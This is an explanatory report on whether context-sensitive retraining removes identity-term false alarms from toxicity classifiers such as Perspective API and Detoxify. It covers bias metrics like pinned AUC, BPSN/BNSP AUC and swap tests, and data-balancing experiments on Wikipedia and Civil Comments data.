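# Does context-sensitive training remove identity-term bias from toxicity classifiers?

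## Toxicity classifiers and false alarms on identity terms

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use these classifiers to sort or block comments, and language model developers use them to clean training text. Since 2017, users and researchers have found that many of these classifiers give high scores to harmless sentences containing identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf" that name a demographic group and are not themselves insults. Developers have responded with context-sensitive training, which here means any retraining meant to make the score depend on how a sentence uses the word and not on the word alone.

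### From a score to a decision

The best-known toxicity classifier is the Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it text and gets back a score, such as 0.9 for the sample comment in Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. A high score would then predict wide agreement that a comment is toxic, even if the insult is mild. However, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a score matches neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among its readers.

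A toxicity score affects a comment only after someone chooses a threshold. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents an add-on for news sites that rejects any comment scoring above a set threshold, 0.8 by default. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless comments. Harmless comments that score above the threshold are false positives, or false alarms, and abusive comments that score below it are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags.

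The harm from a false alarm depends on what the site does next. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a site deletes comments above the threshold, people can hardly discuss the subject there. If moderators instead review comments before publication, starting with the highest-scoring ones, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which is unfair to everyone else.

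### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The people who labelled the training comments had looser instructions, which Rieder and Skop (2021) quote in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Those instructions also included any comment "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing a view. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and an effect on the reader, while a rater could apply the label for either one.

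They also doubt the premise that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts disappeared from their feeds. Toxicity is also a broader category than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, but researchers often use toxicity scores to measure hate speech. This doesn't make the scores useless, but it means that a false alarm is always a disagreement with some group of raters who followed particular instructions.

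### How the models learn

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe the method behind the early models in *Ex Machina*. They took 115,737 comments from Wikipedia Talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work, and asked at least ten crowd workers per comment whether it contained a personal attack. The workers found attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments, so the researchers drew the remaining comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Of those comments, 16.9% contained attacks. Agreement among workers was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

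The classifier then breaks each comment into short runs of words or characters and adjusts the weight of each run until its predictions come close to the labels. If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, the label can be 1, for the majority, or 0.7, for the share. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on the share produced better classifiers, even for predicting the majority's view. A classifier trained on shares gives a score that is the predicted share of raters who would call the comment an attack. With majority labels, the score is the probability that most raters would.

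Most of the research uses three public collections of labelled text. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 Wikipedia Talk comments that raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the larger Civil Comments set in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It has 1,804,875 comments from online forums, 8% of them toxic. Raters also marked which identities are referred to in about 450,000 of these comments, so the set captures phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for listed words would miss. Among comments that refer to homosexual people, 28% are toxic.

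The Founta tweets come from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected five judgements on each of 80,000 tweets and sorted the tweets into abusive, hateful, spam and normal. The released version has 99,996 tweets. Only about 4% of randomly chosen tweets were abusive or hateful, so the researchers drew one tweet in eight from a pool with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Nearly half of the annotators gave their nationality as Venezuelan and about a tenth as American, which matters when the tweets are in an American dialect.

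### "I am a gay man"

Dixon and colleagues reported that early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" was far more common in the toxic training comments than in the rest, so the models learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. Neural networks of this type can capture how the words in a sentence relate to one another. But the data had so few harmless uses of "gay" that a model relying on the word alone made few mistakes in training that would have corrected it. Borkan and colleagues note that machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels unless developers constrain them. Such an association is called a spurious correlation when it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text toxic.

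Members of the public found the same fault in Perspective soon after its launch in 2017. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* repeats two of the toxicity scores they posted, 87% for "I am a gay black woman" and 77% for "I am a woman who is deaf".

Dixon and colleagues define identity-term bias as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. This definition covers missed abuse as well as false alarms, although false alarms prompted their work.

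Bias against an author's dialect is a separate fault. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that Perspective gave a score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", an unremarkable sentence in African American English, and 6% to "I saw him yesterday", though neither sentence names a group. One of the classifiers they trained, using the Founta tweets, wrongly marked 26.0% of harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, against 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. They inferred the dialect from the words in each tweet, so the groups are approximate. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in the classifiers they trained on each of five sets of tweets. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data is unlikely to help with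 "I saw his ass yesterday", and a classifier that passes a test on identity terms may still fail on dialect.

### Three senses of context

The nearest context of an identity term is the rest of the sentence. "I am a gay man" and "I hate all gay people" both contain "gay", but the text given to the classifier contains everything needed to tell them apart. Most context-sensitive training deals with this kind of context.

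Context can also mean the conversation around a comment. A reply may repeat an insult in order to object to it, and only the earlier comment makes that clear. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left out the surrounding discussion and the commenter's past behaviour, so that anyone could test the model by typing in a sentence and so that it would work outside Wikipedia. Perspective also scores each text alone. Rieder and Skop report that its raters saw comments without the conversation, so a classifier cannot learn from their labels how a conversation changes the meaning of a remark.

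Finally, whether a word is offensive can depend on the speaker, since some groups have reclaimed words that remain offensive when outsiders use them. Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test how much the speaker's identity affects raters. With no added information, workers said an African American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of judgements. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have chosen their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

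### What retraining can change

Developers can change the data, for instance by adding harmless comments that contain "gay". They can change the labels by asking raters new questions or giving them more information about each comment. Or they can change the objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that a mistake on a comment about an identity group counts more than other mistakes.

### Perspective and Detoxify in use

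Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used to build a separate group of models. According to Jigsaw, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by 2021. In the same announcement, one newspaper publisher said it had cut human moderation by 60%.

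Sites used the scores in different ways. The comment service Disqus showed them to moderators as tags, El País alerted readers whose comments scored badly, and a tool built with the Times let moderators approve or reject comments in batches. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, saying that models will always make some mistakes, but the Coral add-on rejects comments based on their scores.

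Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. The company Unitary released it as a free software library with three models, named "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual", each trained on data from a different public competition run by Jigsaw. The "unbiased" model was trained using identity labels, and Discourse, a maker of forum software, recommends it over the original. In an example Unitary gives of Detoxify's limits, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, while the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. *Something Just Like TRuST* similarly argues that Perspective relies too much on surface patterns such as swear words.

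The other large use of toxicity classifiers is filtering training data for language models. Developers score web text and discard what the classifier flags, so a false alarm removes a harmless document from the training data. The *Apertus* team (2025), which built an open language model, trained its own toxicity classifiers for nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. The classifier-based filters tested in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) removed much less, under 1% of sentences. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, compared with 2,155 for a profanity checker. A filter that removes little text overall can still remove much of the text by or about one group. Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQIA+ content, and that language models then handle both less well.

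### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

The closure prompted Hartmann and colleagues to survey how researchers had used the tool. They searched three bibliographic databases, read the papers they could obtain, and added 12 more by following citations, for a total of 241. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

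They find that dependence on Perspective caused researchers three problems. First, some claims went beyond what the tool could support. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold brought its F1 score against human judgements of incivility above 0.33 (F1 is a combined measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect). Second, results shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), whom the survey cites, rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer of them toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Third, researchers could not explain the biases they measured, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

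The survey is part of a position paper. One author sorted the surveyed papers by hand, with a language model as a check. The position paper acknowledges that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about them. The researchers have released scores for 5.9 million texts, which will allow some comparisons after Perspective ends but no tests on new sentences.

### The question to answer

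Checking whether retraining removed a bias requires comparing two models, which is hard when classifiers are updated without announcement. The comparison should show whether the retrained model makes fewer false alarms on identity mentions than the original, on which texts, and whether it misses more abuse. The original has to be the same classifier without the bias treatment, since a newer design or a larger data set could by itself lower the score of "I am a gay man". The texts matter because a short invented sentence is much easier to classify than a long comment from a real argument. Missed abuse matters because a classifier that scored every text at 0 would raise no false alarms but would also miss "I hate all gay people".

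## How identity-term bias is measured

Researchers measure identity-term bias in two main ways. They compare a classifier's errors on texts that mention a group with its errors on other texts, or they swap the identity term in a text and measure how much the score changes. Most published figures come from comparing errors, but researchers do this with several formulas, which can give conflicting results for the same classifier.

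Suppose a classifier has scored sixteen comments. Eight mention a certain group, and the other eight, called the background, do not.

| Comments | Scores of toxic comments | Scores of non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Background | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one, but this isn't true across rows. The non-toxic group comment at 0.75 scores higher than the toxic background comments at 0.70 and 0.60, and the non-toxic group comment at 0.65 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.60.

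### Error rates at a threshold

Dixon and colleagues proposed two measures that start from a threshold. They take the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on the whole test set, and the same rates on the texts containing each identity term t. Then they add up the differences over all the terms:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

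If both sums are zero, every term has the same error rates, which is called equality of odds. In the example, the classifier flags half of the harmless group mentions and none of the harmless background comments at a threshold of 0.5. The overall false positive rate is 0.25 and the group's is 0.5, so the group adds 0.25 to the first sum. It adds nothing to the second because the classifier flags all eight toxic comments.

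A term with unusually few false alarms adds as much to these sums as a term with unusually many, and a longer list of terms gives a larger total. Dixon and colleagues used 51 terms, so one model's sum cannot exceed 51, yet they report 74.13 for their original model. They trained each model ten times, so the figure is presumably the total for all ten runs, which would make the average gap about 0.15 per term.

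The result also depends on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which a model's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments, which may be far from the one a website uses. No single threshold sorts all sixteen comments in the example correctly. A threshold of 0.78 would end the false positives for the group, but the classifier would then miss half of the toxic background comments.

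They calculated these measures on a template test, which puts different identity terms into the same sentence frames. "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" counts as non-toxic, and "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible" counts as toxic. The set has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same frames, a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms.

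### Pinned AUC and its withdrawal

Many sites sort comments by toxicity score without setting a threshold. For such uses, researchers prefer the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Calculating a separate AUC for each group can miss the bias entirely. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave much higher scores to comments containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each of the three sets, but 0.79 when they combined the sets. Similarly, the AUC is 1.0 within each row of the sixteen-comment example.

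Their remedy was pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on a mixture of the comments about one group and an equally large sample from the whole test set. In the simulation, it was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words. To summarise a model, they added up the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. A demonstration notebook by Conversation AI (2018), the Jigsaw project behind this work, squares the differences before adding them, so its totals are on a different scale.

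The same team gave up the measure a year later. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Two compare toxic with non-toxic texts within the group and within the background, and the other two compare toxic texts from one with non-toxic texts from the other. The weights depend on the share of the group's texts that are toxic. In the example, all four weights are a quarter, and pinned AUC is 61/64, or 0.953, if the background stands in for the general sample. If two thirds of the group's comments were toxic, with the same spread of scores, the comparison containing the errors would have a weight of 17%, and pinned AUC would rise to 0.968 although the classifier had not changed.

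The team demonstrated the effect on the first version of Perspective by deleting a random half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay". This left 1,136 of 1,514 sentences, two thirds of them toxic. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to an average of 0.91 over 100 such deletions. Toxicity rates also differ between groups in real data such as Civil Comments, where 14% of the comments that refer to women are toxic, compared with 21% for transgender people and 23% for heterosexual people.

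Pinned AUC is still in use. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes it as a way to rank groups by bias. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used it in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) to audit five commercial moderation services. They used equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts for each group, which avoids the distortion. But a low pinned AUC doesn't show whether the classifier raises false alarms about a group, misses abuse of it, or does both.

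### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

In the paper that introduced Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three separate AUCs. Two of them, BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive"), are named for the texts they compare, where "positive" means toxic.

| Measure | Toxic texts from | Non-toxic texts from | Value in the example | Likely meaning of a low value |
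|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | 16/16 = 1.0 | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC | the background | the group | 13/16 = 0.81 | False alarms on harmless mentions |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the background | 16/16 = 1.0 | Missed abuse of the group |

The BPSN figure comes from comparing each toxic background comment with the group's four harmless ones. The toxic comments scored 0.90 and 0.80 outrank all four, the one scored 0.70 outranks three, and the one scored 0.60 outranks two, so 13 of the 16 pairs are ordered correctly. BPSN AUC does not use toxic comments about the group, so doubling their number would not change the result.

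Of the three metrics, BPSN AUC comes closest to capturing the complaint about "I am a gay man", but it measures how comments are ranked, and a website flags comments using a score threshold. Suppose the toxic background comments had scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. BPSN AUC would be a perfect 1.0, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag half of the harmless comments about the group. A high value means a better threshold exists, so a study of false alarms should also report false positive rates at a threshold sites might use.

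### Average equality gaps

Borkan and colleagues added two measures that compare like with like: the group's toxic texts with toxic background texts, and the group's non-toxic texts with non-toxic background texts. For each kind of text,

Average equality gap = ½ − P(background text scores higher than group text)

where P is the probability for two randomly chosen texts, and a tie counts as half. The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means that texts about the group tend to score higher than similar texts from the background. In the example the gap is 0.31 for toxic comments and 0.25 for non-toxic ones, so the classifier scores comments about this group higher whether or not they are toxic. (The same work also gives the gap as an integral, which as printed has the opposite sign. Its tables of results follow the version above.)

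The researchers simulated classifiers with known biases to see which measure detects which fault. After a small upward shift in a group's scores, all three AUCs stayed at 0.99 or above, but both gaps reached 0.42. A large upward shift lowered BPSN AUC to 0.76, and a large downward shift lowered BNSP AUC to 0.77. When the group's scores spread more widely around the same centre, without the scores of toxic and non-toxic texts overlapping, none of the five measures detected the change.

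The gaps can therefore be large even when the differences in scores may have no practical effect. If a classifier scored every harmless comment about a group at 0.10 and every other harmless comment at 0.05, the non-toxic gap would be at its maximum of 0.5, but a site with an ordinary threshold would treat all these comments the same way. Borkan and colleagues consider differences in the AUCs a likely sign of harmful bias, and differences in the gaps alone only a possible sign.

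### The 2019 competition score

Jigsaw built the three AUCs into a contest it ran in 2019 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The score combined them with the overall AUC:

Score = ¼ overall AUC + ¼ M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean over nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. It raises each group's AUC to the power −5, averages the nine results, and raises that average to the power −1/5. The negative power gives more weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the ordinary mean is 0.92 and the power mean is 0.89.

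Even so, the drop from 0.95 to 0.70 for that one group would lower the model's final score by only about 0.015 points, which a modest gain in overall AUC and the other two parts could cancel. A better competition score is therefore weak evidence that a model raises fewer false alarms on any particular group. A better plain average is even weaker evidence, because it gives no extra weight to a group on which the model performs poorly. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), which presents a later debiasing method, reports the three AUCs as averages across identity terms.

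Reimplementations may give different scores from the original. The grading code in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of past Kaggle contests for testing AI agents, uses the same weights and power mean but rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs, which brings back a threshold of 0.5. In the sixteen-comment example, rounding would lower subgroup AUC from 1.0 to 0.75.

### HateCheck

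*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extended template testing to 29 kinds of statement. The researchers drew 59 candidates from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then kept those they could test with a single English text and a clear label. Eighteen of the tests contain hate speech, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble it. Each harmless statement differs slightly from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Some negate hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"), quote it to condemn it, or use reclaimed slurs.

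HateCheck's templates generate the same number of cases for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Dixon and colleagues had no one check the labels of their template sentences, but five trained annotators labelled every HateCheck case. Their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The researchers removed 22 disputed cases and all others made from the same templates, reducing the suite from 3,901 cases to 3,728.

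HateCheck tests for hate speech, not toxicity in general. It labels "You make me sick", addressed to an individual, as non-hateful, but a toxicity classifier would be right to flag it. Röttger and colleagues therefore tested Perspective using its separate score for identity attacks. The test cases are also short, averaging nine words. The researchers warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

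### Changing only the identity term

Swap tests apply the same idea to single sentences. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replaced each identity term in a text with others from a list and averaged the absolute change in score:

Gap for a text = average of |score of the original − score of the swapped version|

Garg and colleagues' original model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a difference of 0.96. Calculating this difference requires no toxicity label, but treating it as bias assumes that both versions deserve the same score. That assumption fails for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues expected fewer such pairs among non-toxic comments, so they measured toxic and non-toxic comments separately. They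 also used only texts of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks), where swapping identity terms is more likely to make sense. The assumption still fails for some harmless texts, such as when "black power" becomes "white power".

A small average change in score can also hide many changed decisions. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. On the Reddit comments, each name's average effect on the toxicity score ranged from almost −0.02 to just over 0.03. But of the comments that the classifier flagged before or after a swap, 10% to 40% were flagged only before or only after, depending on the threshold. Upward and downward shifts partly cancel in an average, and the shifts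 were larger in comments with low initial scores.

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) tests each term in 33 template sentences that range from mild to highly toxic. The method replaces the word "person" with the term and measures how each sentence's toxicity score changes. A neutral term should leave every score unchanged, while a very offensive one should raise them all.

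Two later methods compare the versions of each HateCheck template with one another. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, selected 333 templates that have exactly one version for each of the seven groups, a minimal set in which only the identity term varies. For each group they calculated

Shift = average over templates of (score for the group − median score of the template's seven versions)

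Suppose a harmless template scores 0.6 when it names gay people or Muslims and 0.1 when it names any of the other five groups. The median is 0.1, so the shift is 0.5 for gay people and Muslims and zero for everyone else. Subtracting the mean instead would give the other five groups a negative shift. With this method, Jin and colleagues found bias in all the models they tested, including one trained to reduce it. They averaged hateful and harmless templates together, so a positive shift could mean more false alarms about a group, better detection of hate against it, or both.

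Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, keep the two kinds of error apart. They count errors instead of subtracting scores, on 325 hateful and 96 non-hateful templates:

Excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the template just described produces false alarms only for gay people and Muslims. Its excess error is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, for each of those groups and 0 − 2/6, or −0.33, for each of the others. Wang and Song used the measure on language models and found that some miss more hate against women than against other groups.

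Both methods only compare the groups with one another. The seven excess errors always add up to zero, and a classifier that flagged every harmless sentence about every group would have an excess error of zero for each group. Comparing an identity term with a neutral word such as "person" would reveal the problem.

### Passing one test and failing another

Templates and swaps can isolate the effect of a word, but only for the words on a list, and template sentences are much simpler than real comments. Developers can also add similar sentences to the training data, which may improve test results more than moderation.

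Labelled real comments test a classifier on the ways people actually discuss a group. Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to select some of the comments for identity labelling in Civil Comments, so that raters would often see mentions of identity. Classifiers scored lower on these comments than on templates, and their scores differed more between groups.

Real comments, however, cannot show that the identity term caused an error. Hartmann and colleagues explain in their audit of moderation services that comparing error rates between groups assumes that the labels are right and that the groups' texts are equally difficult. If raters wrongly mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a classifier that does the same will be scored as correct. And if comments about one group quote insults more often, that group will have more false alarms even when its name has no effect on the score.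 Test suites can have the same problem. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and most of the differences in false alarms disappeared when Wang and Song compared only identical templates.

Swap tests avoid both assumptions, but a classifier can treat two groups alike and be wrong about both. One of Garg and colleagues' models replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, so its gap for those terms is always zero. It scores "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. A classifier can also have equal error rates for two terms and still fail a swap test. If the terms appear in entirely different kinds of comment, it can classify every comment in the test set correctly but make mistakes when the terms are swapped.

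Checking only for equal accuracy across groups would have missed the faults of two tools that Röttger and colleagues tested with HateCheck in the winter of 2020–21. SiftNinja, a commercial tool, was between 23% and 28% accurate for every group because it missed almost all hate speech. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group, but it judged only 48.2% of the non-hateful cases correctly. Most of its mistakes were on negated hate, quoted hate and reclaimed slurs.

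Retraining a model can shrink the difference in false alarms between two groups either by lowering them for one group or by raising them for the other. When Garg and colleagues replaced identity terms with a placeholder, the toxicity score of "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, while that of "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

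## Experiments that change the training data

Dixon and colleagues blamed the high toxicity score for "I am a gay man" on a shortage of harmless comments containing "gay", so they added more. Later researchers have resampled existing comments, left out comments about identity groups, hidden identity terms from the classifier, or generated new text.

### Harmless passages from Wikipedia

Dixon and colleagues used a hand-made list of 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all 127,820 of their Wikipedia Talk comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of the whole set. The difference was much smaller for "black" (0.7% against 0.6%), and "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than overall.

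Google's developer lesson *Pinpointing the Bias* adds that the toxic labels were correct. Slides published by Data Council give more examples of false alarms. A classifier trained without any correction scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46.

Dixon and colleagues took the missing examples from Wikipedia articles, because labelling more comments would have been expensive. They assumed that the article text was non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 samples confirmed this for 99.5%. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the neural networks in the experiment were sensitive to length. If all the harmless passages about gay people had been long, a network might have kept flagging short ones.

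The researchers added 4,620 passages, which enlarged the training set by 3.6%. To test whether any extra encyclopedia text would have the same effect, they trained a control model on the original data plus 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained the original, control and balanced models ten times each, using the same network design.

### The balancing arithmetic

The published frequencies are enough to estimate how many harmless comments each term needed. Suppose that 9.6% of comments are toxic. The toxic share of the comments containing "gay" is then

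0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 0.576, or about 58%.

Of the 127,820 comments, about 639 contain "gay", and about 368 of those are toxic. For 368 toxic comments to make up 9.6% of the total, there must be about 3,835 comments with the word. The training set is therefore short of about 3,200 harmless ones. The toxicity rate cancels out of this calculation, which leaves a simpler formula:

Harmless comments needed = all comments × (term's share of toxic comments − term's share of all comments)

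| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Harmless comments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 3,200 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 770 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 310 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 260 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 130 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 130 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 80 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | none |

Dixon and colleagues published frequencies for 13 of their 51 terms. By this formula, the nine that are over-represented in toxic comments need about 4,900 more harmless examples in total, close to the 4,620 that the researchers added. The word "gay" accounts for about two thirds of the 4,900.

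The 58% depends on the toxicity rate of 9.6%, which Dixon and colleagues gave only for their test set of 31,866 comments. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted the words in the whole collection of 159,686 comments and found the same rate. "Gay" appeared in 868 comments, 57.4% of them toxic. Because the published 3% is rounded, the shortage for "gay" is nearer 3,500 than 3,200 when calculated from these more exact counts. Neither estimate accounts for comment length, but Dixon and colleagues balanced the comments separately at each length.

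### A smaller bias

| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | Pinned AUC equality difference | AUC on template sentences | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 6.37 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Control (random passages) | 77.72 | 36.91 | 6.84 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 4.07 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

Balancing the training data reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, so most of the unevenness remained. Zhang and colleagues reprint the figures for the original and balanced models as 7.413 and 5.294, which supports reading the originally published figures as totals for ten runs. If they are, balancing reduced the average gap per term from about 0.15 to 0.10. Dixon and colleagues noted that performance was still not completely uniform across terms.

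The choice of passages mattered, since random ones in the control left all three equality differences slightly higher than before. The balanced model's false negative rates also became more even, and its AUC on ordinary comments was almost unchanged, so it did not improve by missing more abuse.

The comparison is fair because only the training data differed, and because the short template sentences did not resemble the added encyclopedia passages. But the researchers used the same list of terms to diagnose the shortage and to fill the templates, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a group whose name is not on the list. They also did not measure false alarms separately for each group on real comments that mention it.

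### Balancing a larger collection

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Civil Comments with a different small neural network. They added 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia collection and averaged ten runs. On the same template test, the false positive equality difference fell 94%, from 3.088 to 0.180. AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.928, and the false negative equality difference barely changed.

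The original model in this experiment had much less bias to remove. It flagged only 3.5% of the harmless template sentences, and its AUC on the templates was already 0.993. The bias may therefore have nearly disappeared as much because the templates were easy for a model trained on 1.8 million comments as because of the balancing.

The effect of extra data on accuracy varies similarly. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared data augmentation techniques on classifiers ranging from a word-frequency model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They found that the benefit depended on the combination of data set, model and technique. They report results for hate speech detection, not for false alarms on identity terms.

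Zhang and colleagues also achieved balance without adding any text, by making some comments count more than others in training. Each comment gets the weight

Weight = (share of all comments with its label) ÷ (share of comments with its identity term that have its label)

With the counts for "gay", a toxic comment gets a weight of 0.096 ÷ 0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 ÷ 0.426, or 2.12. One harmless comment counts as much as about 13 toxic ones, and the toxic share of the total weight returns to 9.6%. In the experiment, the researchers estimated the weights from both a comment's identity terms and its length.

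On the Wikipedia comments, weighting reduced the false positive equality difference to 4.798, compared with 5.294 for added passages and 7.413 for the original data. On Civil Comments, weighting reduced the difference to 0.085. It also slightly lowered AUC on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.956 on Wikipedia and from 0.928 to 0.922 on Civil Comments. A small loss is to be expected, because the weights train the classifier as if comments mentioning gay people were toxic no more often than others, although in the test comments they are.

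### Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments

Balancing the training data can also make false alarms more common. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) found that 14.9% of the Civil Comments that mention an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. They built a new training set with 50,000 comments of each of four kinds: toxic with an identity mention, harmless with one, toxic without one, and harmless without one.

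Some of these comments were artificial. The researchers wrote templates, filled them with identity terms or slurs, and paraphrased the results with a neural network. For example, "I am black and I feel that this issue is important to me" became "I'm black and I think this problem is significant to me".

The researchers compared each retrained model with a model of the same design trained on the original data, and tested both on real comments. For their best model, a small neural network, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% on comments mentioning an identity and from 1% to 6% on other comments. The ratio between the two rates fell from three to less than two, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced bias. But the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 5, and the model was almost four times as likely as before to flag a harmless comment mentioning an identity.

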